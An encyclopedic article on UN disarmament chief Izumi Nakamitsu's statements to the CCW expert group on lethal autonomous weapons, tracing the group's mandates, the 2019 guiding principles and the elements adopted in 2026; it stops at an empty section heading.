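# Izumi Nakamitsu's statements to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons

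## The expert group, the UN disarmament office and Nakamitsu's role

Izumi Nakamitsu, a Japanese UN official, has headed the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) since 2017 as High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. In November of that year, a Group of Governmental Experts ("the Group") opened formal talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems ("autonomous weapons"), which can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator. The Group meets under a treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Nakamitsu has urged the Group to produce a concrete result, and her office supplies its secretariat, but states make the decisions. In November 2026 they told the Group to draft an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding.

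### The Convention and its protocols

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to deal with conventional weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It builds on international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm. The Convention itself contains only general provisions. Rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, of which there are five so far, and states can add another if enough of them are concerned about a new kind of weapon.

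In a briefing in New York in May 2025 (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*), the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, Chair of the Group, said that 128 states had joined the CCW as High Contracting Parties. They include all the major military powers, which he saw as an important difference from some other weapons treaties.

The protocol on blinding laser weapons shows how the structure works. States adopted it in 1995, and it counts as a ban on a weapon that no one had yet used. A state that joins the Convention is not automatically bound by every protocol. By May 2026 the laser protocol had 111 parties, 17 fewer than the Convention, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. A protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that chose to join it, so even a strict text would not restrict the leading military powers'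 weapons if those powers stayed out.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Delegations have argued for years about which weapons belong in this category. The answer matters because any later prohibition or duty would apply only to those weapons. In his 2025 briefing, in den Bosch named three controversial points: whether to include existing defensive systems, what role a human operator must have, and whether to separate lethal from non-lethal weapons.

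A broad definition could bring under new rules the guns and missiles that some armed forces already use to shoot down incoming projectiles automatically. The operator's role is hard to define because someone is involved with every weapon at some stage. Taking a device out of its box before use would "probably not" count as human intervention, in den Bosch told his audience, but he did not claim to know exactly where the line is. A definition that requires lethality could leave out a system built to destroy equipment.

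States also disagreed about whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should include target identification, in which a system recognises an object as a target before selecting and attacking one. Requiring this function would mean that fewer weapons meet the definition. Researchers at the Singapore institute RSIS (2026), who attended the Group's March 2026 session, saw agreement beginning to form on including identification. The Chair had already included it in his December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components.

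On 4 September 2026 the Group agreed on slightly different wording. It now describes weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The Group excluded cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and timing, 日本時事新聞 reported.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts that the change is harmless. Under the older phrase, he argues, a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would fall outside the system, since the battery can fire without the data. "Operating together" is looser. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, the parts that spot a target and fire at it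 may change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination is the weapon. Because the definition depends on what a system is capable of, equipment that merely could feed into an attack might need the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided terms that they might understand differently. Most of them may well have intended that meaning, but his explanation from the chair is not part of the agreed wording, and Sari expects the unresolved questions to come back in any future negotiations.

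### From mandate to report

The CCW's member states first took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. Informal meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an online history of the talks. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference, one of the larger conferences that states hold about every five years, established the Group. The CCW's *Final report* (2017) restates that decision. The Group's first formal session ran from 13 to 17 November 2017.

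Any High Contracting Party can send a delegation to the expert group, and other states, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), campaign groups and academics attend as observers. Observers can contribute papers and expertise, but only the High Contracting Parties take decisions.

Each round of work starts with a mandate, in which the High Contracting Parties set the Group's task, duration and deadline. They agreed the mandate for 2024 to 2026, the first to run for three years, at their meeting of November 2023, and the CCW's *Final report* (2025) reproduces it. The Group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant working out what a future agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be a treaty or something weaker. The Group had ten meeting days a year and had to report to the Seventh Review Conference in November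 2026, though the Parties preferred that it finish before the end of 2025.

Even a three-year mandate depends, sometimes precariously, on the annual meeting of the High Contracting Parties, which sets the Group's dates and approves the cost estimates. In September 2025 three groups of states told the secretariat they could not find a chairperson for that year's meeting. A Ugandan ambassador, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero, became available in October, on the understanding that states would shorten the meeting from three days to one and deal only with administrative and procedural decisions. They did so, and the meeting set the Group's dates for 2026.

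The Group meets in Geneva, in recent years for two separate weeks. That is little time to negotiate a text that so many governments have to accept. At the start of the final week, on 31 August 2026, in den Bosch warned delegates that they had the meeting room for only 30 more hours, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

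The Chair therefore does much of the drafting between sessions. Under the report of the GGE on LAWS (2022), states designate the Chair by consensus through a written silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. In den Bosch worked from a "rolling text", his running draft of the possible elements, and diplomats from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland helped him sound out other governments. He issued a new version on 5 June 2026, consulted the High Contracting Parties on 19 and 22 June and met the observers on 24 June. A draft final report followed on 7 July and further suggestions on 11 August, with three more consultations before the session opened. On 3 September delegations received a revised draft and the Chair proposed a first reading of it, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that meeting. Delegations adopted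 the report the next day.

The High Contracting Parties require the Group to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus, which here means that no government formally objects. Delegations do not vote, and a government that dislikes a paragraph can let it pass by staying silent. If even one government objects, the text fails, however many others support it.

The rule applies to procedure as well as substance. When the August 2026 session opened, Russia accepted the rules of procedure on condition that the Chair kept applying them to non-governmental organisations as he had before. The Russian delegate warned that if those organisations accused states of anything, the decision would be void and the Group would have to reconsider it.

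In den Bosch defended the slow pace this produces. He preferred an agreement "with everybody on board" to a quick one with little support among the states that matter militarily. The drawback is that an objecting state may prefer to have no new rules at all.

An adopted report is not binding. It goes to the High Contracting Parties, who decide what follows at their annual meeting or at a Review Conference. When in den Bosch presented the Group's report in September 2026 to the committee preparing the Seventh Review Conference, he recommended that states consider and endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the Group should continue, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November the conference endorsed the elements and gave the Group a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The treaty advocate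 Magnus Løvold (2026) quoted that phrase with evident disappointment in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The Group is to report again in 2028.

### What the High Representative can and cannot do

Nakamitsu is an Under-Secretary-General, a senior official of the UN Secretariat. The Group takes its instructions from the states that have joined the CCW. She can address those states, urge them to act and offer them help, but she has no vote, cannot block a consensus, and does not chair the meetings or draft the text.

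The opening of the August 2026 session illustrates the arrangement. The Chair, In den Bosch, read out the mandate and then asked the secretariat to play a video message from Nakamitsu. She thanked him for his leadership, pressed delegates to reach consensus, and said, "My office and I stand ready to support you in this endeavour." He thanked her for her encouragement and turned to the adoption of the agenda. No delegation had to respond to her request.

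The Secretary-General, who is Nakamitsu's superior, and the president of the ICRC have called for a legally binding instrument. Robert in den Bosch, the Group's chair, told states in 2025 that this went beyond the Group's mandate. Only the High Contracting Parties could change the mandate, not Nakamitsu or the Secretary-General.

Nakamitsu is left with persuasion, backed by some diplomatic help. In a budget document for 2026, the United Nations gave UNODA the task of supporting negotiations, offering "expertise and practical solutions" and trying to reconcile states' positions. Her place in the speaking order also helps, since in August 2026 every delegation in the room heard her before any government spoke.

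Autonomous weapons are one of many issues Nakamitsu handles. UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2025)* (2025) lists a video message she sent to the Group on 3 March 2025 and an address she gave the same day to states that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Later that month she briefed the Security Council on a chemical weapons resolution and spoke at the 50th anniversary of the Biological Weapons Convention. When states held informal consultations on autonomous weapons on 12 May, a UNODA director, Adedeji Ebo, gave the welcoming remarks.

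### What her office does for the Group

Her staff contribute more steadily, above all the CCW Implementation Support Unit, a team within UNODA that serves as the Convention's secretariat. The head of the unit was one of the two secretaries at the 2016 Review Conference, and CCW records list an official from UNODA's Geneva branch as the conference's secretary-general. Three political affairs officers from the same branch staffed the one-day meeting in 2025.

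The unit sends out agendas, attendance notes and successive drafts, and collects written comments on the procedural part of the Group's report. UNODA staff therefore handle nearly every paper in the process, but the Chair remains responsible for the drafts. The unit circulated the rolling text in June 2026 and the draft report in July on the Chair's behalf.

UNODA's page for the 2026 sessions has the drafts, working papers, recordings and a calendar of side events. The side events included four workshops at which the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, invited delegates to apply the law to invented battlefield situations. Readers can compare successive drafts on the page, but its record of who argued for what is less complete because UNODA posts a statement only if the delegation has sent it in. To follow the other statements, readers have to watch the recordings or rely on automatic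 transcripts that the secretariat does not check.

UNODA also explains the talks to governments that do not follow them in Geneva. It gave in den Bosch time to speak at the New York consultations in May 2025. In October, the Netherlands held another briefing in New York, alongside the General Assembly's disarmament committee. UNODA's published account, *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025), covers both the progress and the remaining disagreements over prohibitions.

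The CCW Sponsorship Programme paid for ten delegates who could not otherwise have come to the August 2026 session, with money from Australia, China, Germany, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Slovenia. In den Bosch told them he hoped the week would encourage them to consider joining the Convention, so the programme is partly a way to recruit new members. It relies on contributions, and the High Contracting Parties appealed for more at their 2025 meeting, including from states that have not joined.

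The rest of the work depends on states paying what they owe. In 2025 the High Contracting Parties made all the following year's meetings "subject to available resources" and recalled an earlier appeal to members to meet their financial obligations. The CCW's estimated costs for 2026 were $620,900 for the support unit's staff and $299,100 for the five-day Review Conference. 日本時事新聞, citing the adopted version of the final document, reported that the conference then approved one more full-time post in the unit to handle the growing workload. The same article gives the estimated cost of ten days of Group meetings as $348,700. The next five of those days begin on 1 March 2027.

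## Her early messages and the 2019 guiding principles

Nakamitsu spoke about autonomous weapons before the Group first met. In October 2017 she told the General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, that rapid advances in civilian and military AI should continue to give impetus to formal talks under the CCW. *Outreach at the UN in New York*, by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, records the remark. The campaign is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty banning these weapons, and its representatives met her for an hour that month.

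The talks needed impetus. The Group was due to meet in August 2017, but the session was cancelled because the CCW was short of money after some states paid their contributions late or not at all. Several delegations complained about this in the First Committee.

### The 2017 foreword

For the November session, UNODA (2017) published *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a set of essays by specialists in law, security, robotics, ethics and military affairs. In her foreword, Nakamitsu raised legal concerns because it might be hard to establish who was accountable for an attack. She also asked whether people were comfortable with "outsourcing life and death decisions to machines" and warned that the weapons could make it easier to resort to force and could attract unscrupulous armed groups.

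She considered the matter urgent because no technical barrier remained. Armed forces had already deployed autonomous systems in places such as the open seas, generally far from civilians. If anything still kept governments from using them against people or near towns, it was a norm against doing so. From the informal talks of 2014 to 2016, she inferred an "emergent consensus" that humans should not entirely delegate to machines the decisions to select and attack a target.

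The word "entirely" is open to broad interpretation. Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, described a difficult case in the same volume, in which a mobile weapon searches a wide area for a long time with nobody supervising it. The commander decided to authorise the launch but does not know exactly where or when the attack will happen, and so may be unable to judge whether it would harm too many civilians. A government could still say that this commander had not delegated everything.

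Governments also disagreed on whether to turn the supposed consensus into rules. In the First Committee that October, Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan repeated their calls for a ban, while Russia warned against "preventive limitations or prohibitions", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

Nakamitsu did not take a side on that. She hoped the session would let states build understanding, exchange views and "explore areas of normative convergence", meaning rules on which their opinions were drawing closer. UN Geneva's press release for the session, *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to Meet*, included the same line. This modest aim suited the plan of the Group's first Chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, who wanted delegates to start with the state of the technology and a common vocabulary and leave policy options for the next stage.

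### Which sessions she addressed

Nakamitsu sent the Group at least three messages between 2017 and 2023. She apparently sent none to the first session, since UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2017)* (2017) lists no address to the Group. Its entries for 13 November, the day the session opened, concern nuclear weapons, small arms and Syria's chemical weapons. On 24 November the director of UNODA's Geneva branch read a message from her to the High Contracting Parties.

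In 2018 Nakamitsu sent messages to both sessions of the expert group, on 9 April and 27 August. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) confirms that Anja Kaspersen, then the Geneva director, read them out. UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2018)* (2018) includes the remarks Kaspersen made on her behalf at the High Contracting Parties' meeting on 21 November.

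In her April message, Nakamitsu again addressed convergence, telling delegates that they already agreed on some things and should focus on those areas to make real progress, according to Pytlak's (2018) daily conference report, *One coin, two sides*. But in that day's general debate, states still disagreed about what to negotiate. Austria and the African states wanted a binding prohibition, France and Germany proposed a non-binding political declaration, and the United States opposed negotiating any document, binding or not.

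UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2019)* (2019) again lists no address to the Group. This alone would be weak evidence that she gave none, because the list also omits two messages she certainly sent that year, one to a symposium in Tokyo and one to the High Contracting Parties. But the openings of the Group's sessions also suggest that she did not address it. In March, Secretary-General António Guterres sent the opening message. In August, the Chair gave the only opening remarks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), a collection kept by the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation.

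Her next confirmed message was a video statement on 7 March 2022, which appears in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The report mentions no statement from her at the second session, in July.

### How the principles came about

The Group finished its 2018 work with ten "possible guiding principles". Delegations affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so no government gave up its position on a treaty by accepting them. In 2019 the Group added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction. It became principle (c), and the principles after it each moved down a letter.

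The Group had difficulty reaching agreement. Its August 2019 session lasted two days, and the final meeting ended at 3:08 in the morning, according to Acheson's *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (2019). The Group then recommended that the High Contracting Parties endorse the eleven principles. Germany told the First Committee in October that the Group had never before asked the Parties to take action. The Parties endorsed the principles at their meeting of 13 to 15 November 2019 and attached them to their final report, according to the CCW record of that report.

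### What the eleven principles contain

The opening paragraph and principle (a) state that international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the Group, and that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including any autonomous ones. Richard Moyes critiqued the text paragraph by paragraph in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), published by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for closer scrutiny of weapons. He pointed out that no state had disputed this point about humanitarian law. He was more troubled that the text does not mention human rights law, which matters when someone uses a weapon outside the fighting of an armed conflict.

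Principles (b), (c) and (d) concern human responsibility. Under (b), humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under (c), added in 2019, human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law. The extent and quality of this interaction depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. Under (d), states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

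Moyes found (c) useful, but only as a placeholder. "Operational context" might mean one particular attack or only that the weapon will operate at sea. He also saw a problem that (b) and (d) do not address. An army could give a weapon so much freedom of action that its commander would be formally accountable for the results without being responsible for them in any reasonable sense.

Two principles require states to examine weapons before using them. Principle (e) restates the existing treaty duty to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances, so Moyes thought it added nothing. Principle (g) calls for risk assessments and mitigation measures during the design, development, testing and deployment of emerging technologies in any weapon. Moyes saw some promise in its looser wording. States could read it as covering the harm that a type of weapon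 does over many attacks, which the law of armed conflict does not measure.

Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire these weapons should consider physical security, protection against hacking and false data, and the risk that the weapons will spread or that terrorist groups will obtain them. Much of this could apply to any modern weapon.

The remaining four principles set limits on the debate itself:

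- (h) States should consider how the technologies might help in upholding compliance with the law. The United States was the main promoter of this idea, which counters the view that autonomy in weapons brings only dangers.
- (i) Policy measures should not treat the technologies as if they were human. Moyes considered this a fair reminder, because even opponents of the weapons sometimes complain that a machine cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage, when the law places that duty on people.
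- (j) Discussions and measures should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of autonomous technology, or access to them. Moyes thought the fear of hampering progress was out of touch with reality, and noted that the ban on blinding lasers had not held back civilian technology.
- (k) The CCW offers "an appropriate framework" for the issue. The text does not call it the only one, which left room for those who wanted to take the matter elsewhere.

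### What they leave undecided

The principles ban nothing and define neither autonomous weapons nor human control. The word "control" appears only in (d), in reference to the military chain of command.

The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) records disagreement over human control. Many delegations argued that "meaningful human control" was necessary for compliance with the law, but others doubted that the term was useful because people interpreted it so differently. Delegations were divided on whether an operator must supervise a weapon in real time, which many existing weapons do not allow. Several thought control depended on being able to intervene after activation, and others replied that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene.

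The choice of instrument was just as open. Proposals in 2019 included a binding treaty, with a moratorium in the meantime, and a political declaration that might build on the principles. A new proposal was a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, modelled on a 2008 document about private military companies. Some states still wanted no new legal measures.

Governments could therefore interpret the principles as they liked. The Netherlands told the First Committee in 2020 that the principles reflected a common understanding that humans must have "some form of control" over autonomous weapons, which is more definite than anything in their text. Finland called the principles an excellent basis for a practical outcome. Both statements are in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *75th UN Assembly* (2020). France and Germany attached the principles to a declaration by the Alliance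 for Multilateralism, a diplomatic initiative. Moyes remarked that this let them claim to have delivered the political declaration they had proposed, although the content was unchanged.

The campaigners' coalition told the First Committee in October 2019 that further "guiding principles" were "a form of diplomatic treading water". After the November meeting, Reaching Critical Will judged that the agreed outcomes reflected "the lowest common denominator". Consensus texts usually do, but this one still has some value because the United States, which in 2018 had not wanted to negotiate even a political document, accepted in writing that humans remain responsible for the use of these weapons.

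### Her words and the Secretary-General's

Nakamitsu (2019) welcomed the principles in February 2019, when there were still ten. In *Video Message to the Open Symposium for Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, she told an audience in Tokyo that she was pleased with the Group's "substantive outcome". She asked states to build on what they already agreed on, above all "the need to retain human control over the use of force". This went beyond the agreed text, which requires human responsibility but not human control.

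She also told the symposium that the Secretary-General wanted a ban. Her own request, in English, was for states to "identify how to move forward". She was more direct in her closing lines in Japanese, saying that people must prevent AI and similar technologies from being turned into autonomous killing weapons and harming the security of individuals and states.

Five weeks later, on 25 March, Møller (2019), the head of the UN's Geneva office, read out Guterres's *Message to the meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts*. Guterres said that machines with the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement were "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant and should be prohibited by international law". He said he knew of no state or armed force that favoured such weapons. He praised the principles for drawing "an important line in the sand" and quoted the one on human responsibility.

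The rest of Guterres's message was much closer to the way Nakamitsu usually spoke. He acknowledged that some delegations thought new law was necessary while others preferred political measures and guidelines. He said their task was to narrow these differences and find the most effective way forward. He wanted a prohibition, but he did not tell the Group that it had to negotiate a treaty.

In New York that October, at the opening of the First Committee, Nakamitsu welcomed the guiding principles but reminded states that they had more to do if humans were to stay "at all times in control over the use of force". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019) quotes the sentence. Its last words come almost exactly from the disarmament agenda that Guterres had published in May 2018. The Campaign's *UN head calls for a ban* reports that he offered in that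 agenda to help states work out new measures to the same end, including "legally binding arrangements". Nakamitsu repeated the aim but did not mention such arrangements.

She was less reserved on 21 October, when she repeated Guterres's call for an urgent ban at a side event the campaign organised and praised civil society for giving impetus to the talks. UNODA's *The urgent need for a treaty to retain meaningful human control* (2019) keeps the event's title, which made the organisers' own position plain. Three weeks later, the High Contracting Parties met in Geneva to consider the principles. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2019) records a message delivered on her behalf before the general debate.

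Guterres and Nakamitsu seem to have differed in role more than in substance. Guterres could state a political position as head of the organisation. Nakamitsu's staff had to serve every delegation in the Group, including those that rejected a ban, and in the First Committee she chose words that almost any of them could accept. She repeated his demand for a ban when she spoke to campaigners. Timing also explains part of the contrast, because her 2017 foreword appeared a year before Guterres called for a ban at a technology conference in Lisbon.

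The two formulas still differ. Guterres wanted to prohibit machines that kill without human involvement. A requirement of human control could go further by restricting a weapon that a person has activated but cannot properly supervise. It could also be weaker, if governments accepted a loose definition of control. Pytlak reported that someone at the April 2018 session had argued that calls for a prohibition and for meaningful human control were two sides of the same coin. That is true only if "control" is defined strictly, which the Group had not done.

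### From 2020 to 2023

The Group met in September 2020 but produced no report that year because of COVID-19, according to UNODA. In October, Nakamitsu told the First Committee that the pandemic had not slowed "the ceaseless development of new technology". She urged governments to move the diplomacy forward, above all so that people would stay "in control of weapons and the use of force". This was essentially her 2019 message, with more emphasis on how fast the technology was moving.

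When she gave her video statement in March 2022, the Group had a broader task. The Sixth Review Conference of December 2021 had asked it to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking the existing CCW protocols into account as examples. Argentina, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and other states submitted a draft for a sixth protocol. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed principles and good practices instead.

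The Group did not choose between them. Its July 2022 report listed options from legally binding instruments to no further legal measures, much as in 2018. Delegations added some detail on responsibility, recognising that a state is internationally responsible for any wrongful act that involves these weapons, and that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with international humanitarian law. In 2023 the Group affirmed that compliance with that law must extend over a weapon's whole life cycle, according to Digital Watch, and agreed that any description of the weapons should take future technical developments into account.

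## Her calls for a concrete outcome, 2024 to 2026

In March 2026, Pakistan's delegate told the Group that its 2023 session had ended with delegations sitting until one or two in the morning, asking each other whether they could live with each passage. They "ended up deleting almost everything from the report", he said, according to the United Nations transcript.

In November 2023 the High Contracting Parties gave the Group a new mandate that required "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in addition to the possible measures they had asked for previously.

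A month before the Parties agreed the mandate, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the ICRC, called on world leaders to finish negotiating a legally binding instrument by 2026, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The two timetables conflicted, because the Group's report on possible elements was not due until that same year.

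Guterres had some support for new rules. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 47 states in favour of some form of prohibition or regulation among the 58 submissions to his 2024 report on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. That count covers a wide range of proposals, and many military powers opposed a treaty or were undecided.

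### The rolling text

In den Bosch proposed the rolling text in late August 2024, at the Group's second session that year, after combining the ideas states had put forward at the first. By 18 December 2025 the text had five parts, covering the description of the weapons, the application of international humanitarian law, prohibitions and conditions of use, precautions over a weapon's life cycle, and responsibility.

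The third part followed what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which prohibits some systems and regulates the others. States were not to use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects they could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. They needed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for the rest. The draft listed ways to achieve this, including a cap on the number of attacks a weapon could carry out by itself.

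Agreement on all of this was provisional. The GGE on LAWS draft opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any government could reopen a paragraph in the final week, and several did.

### Her remarks in 2025 and early 2026

Nakamitsu's video message of 3 March 2025 came at the start of a week in which delegations argued at length about human control. In the one sentence that Laura Varella of Reaching Critical Will quotes in *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice* (2025), Nakamitsu told delegates that their work could shape the future of warfare in a way that upheld "international humanitarian law, human rights, and humanity". She did not ask for a particular kind of agreement in that sentence, but her mention of human rights was pointed, since Varella listed human rights and ethics among the subjects missing from the Group's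 debate.

Nakamitsu was more specific in October. In her *Remarks to the Opening of the 80th Session of the First Committee* (2025), she hoped the Group would "produce ambitious elements on concrete regulations" and said states must preserve human judgement and control in the use of force. "Regulations" suggests rules that someone has to obey, but the word leaves open whether they should be in a treaty, national law or a code that governments follow voluntarily.

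She also warned in that speech that the UN's cash shortage had forced her office to cut back. She said the Secretariat could not deliver "the same for less" and asked governments to weigh any new mandate against the money available.

On 2 March 2026 she sent another video message for the opening of the next session. UNODA's *High Representative Izumi Nakamitsu Delivers a Video Message* (2026) confirms the date and the occasion but does not reproduce her words. At the end of that week, in den Bosch told delegates he would "personally see it as a failure" if they could report only that they had held a good discussion.

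### The message of 31 August 2026

Her message to the final session is in the United Nations transcript, and it is short enough to take point by point.

She began by saying that the Group's delegations had made "significant progress" towards a shared understanding of how to characterise the weapons, how humanitarian law applies, which prohibitions and restrictions might be possible, and how to ensure compliance and accountability. These topics closely follow the parts of the rolling text. Her assessment was generous on prohibitions, where delegations remained far apart.

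She then said the task for the week was to "consolidate areas of convergence, bridge the remaining divergences" and reach consensus on a set of elements and other possible measures. Her wording is almost the same as the mandate's, but it omits "without prejudging its nature". She put nothing in its place, so the omission is not a request for a treaty. She asked all delegations for flexibility and compromise, without distinguishing those that wanted strict rules from those that wanted none.

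Third, she said that the "window for effective international action is narrowing" and that states needed guardrails before the weapons became more widespread. In her 2017 foreword, nine years earlier, she had been concerned with the norm against using such weapons on people rather than with their spread.

Finally, she urged delegates to turn their work into "a concrete and meaningful outcome", by which she meant a report that reflected the depth of their discussions and the urgency of the problem. Agreed elements, she said, would give states "a solid foundation for future decisions".

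The message does not contain the words "treaty", "negotiate" or "binding". It also does not mention human control, although she had called for it in October and many times before. The paragraphs on control were among the most disputed of the week, and in den Bosch took them into informal evening talks. Nakamitsu may have avoided the phrase for that reason.

Six days earlier, Guterres and Spoljaric had renewed their appeal in very different language. They wrote that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines autonomously targeting humans. They urged states to go beyond "incremental discussions" and decide at the November Review Conference to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument. They gave no new date for finishing, although their original deadline was four months away and negotiations had not started.

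Nakamitsu did not mention this appeal. Just before the secretariat played her video, in den Bosch had again told the Group to keep to its mandate, "Nothing less, but also nothing more". Her silence is therefore weak evidence that she disagreed with Guterres, whose call for a ban she had repeated to campaigners in 2019.

### What the Group adopted

Robert in den Bosch "stopped the clock" on the evening of Friday 4 September, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting continue past its deadline without changing its official date. Human Rights Watch, which supports a treaty, reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the talks ended in the early hours of Saturday.

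The elements start with the characterisation of autonomous weapons. The United Nations transcript records in den Bosch's explanation, before adoption, of how the Group understood it. The characterisation depends on what a system can do. In March 2025 Singapore had suggested covering only weapons "designed to kill", but the Group did not adopt proposals based on a weapon's purpose or main function. A manufacturer could not avoid the characterisation by marketing a lethal system as a means of destroying equipment.

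He also explained the exception for attacks in which people choose the specific target and the timing. They may choose a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they only give the weapon a category, such as any vehicle of a certain type, and leave it to find the vehicles, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

The elements also require control and human judgement so that the use of these weapons complies with the law. States should operate the weapons under responsible human command and suitably limit an operation's scale, target types, duration and geographical area, 日本時事新聞 reported. These limits address Neil Davison's 2017 case of an unsupervised weapon searching a wide area. A commander who confines an attack to one hour and one stretch of road is more likely to know which civilians might be there.

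States should be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon where feasible. The December draft did not limit this to feasible cases and called for deactivation "in a timely manner", self-destruction or a similar mechanism. A measure against a weapon changing its own mission also seems to have remained, since Türkiye said on the last evening that it understood the relevant paragraph to permit navigation and self-protection within limits a human had already authorised.

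The December draft had "human judgement and control". On 1 September, Human Rights Watch asked delegations to attach "human" to both nouns, in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Türkiye and in den Bosch later referred to "control and human judgment", which appears to be the agreed wording. The change may prove important because, read literally, the new wording requires human judgement without specifying who or what exercises control. The separate measure on human command makes that reading less plausible, though not impossible.

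Other measures apply before an attack. States should review whether a weapon is lawful and make sure people can understand its use and likely effects. They should also guard against bias in data and AI models, which could lead a system to misidentify people or objects, and against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The December draft had mentioned both kinds of bias but named only data sets as a source of the first.

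None of this creates a new obligation. Türkiye wanted the record to show its view that even the paragraphs with "must" only reflect duties a state already has, and that references to control do not require constant direct supervision.

### What delegations left out

The final text is weaker than the draft from the start of the week. According to Human Rights Watch, delegations removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the scope from international law in general to international humanitarian law. The following week, according to the UN transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

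Of these changes, the removal of "predictability" and the related terms is the most serious for military practice. A commander has to foresee what a weapon will do in order to judge whether an attack is lawful, and investigators need a record of what it did to find out why it went wrong. In den Bosch had tried to keep these terms on 3 September. He acknowledged that some delegations did not accept them as agreed legal terms, but added an explanation of each because many others valued them.

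The December version had another paragraph, under which states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully. Some governments rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. He deleted the paragraph himself and left the matter to possible future negotiations, according to the United Nations transcript. The elements therefore focus on how armed forces use the weapons and cover much less about who builds or sells them.

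The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked for two additions that were not in the July draft. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire the weapons.

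Its other proposal would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian service before the strike. A weapon programmed to attack the bus might not detect the change. A tank is far less likely to become a protected object. Earlier versions of the rolling text contained such a restriction, but delegations did not restore it.

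Human Rights Watch and the ICRC differ on how much remains of the first tier. Human Rights Watch counted restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law among the report's positive elements. The ICRC was more critical in a later working paper. According to a summary by 日本時事新聞, the ICRC said the Group had failed to agree on the substance of prohibitions and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. It also said that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text. The ICRC's view is more convincing, because it was already illegal to use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

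### Responsibility, from 2019 to 2026

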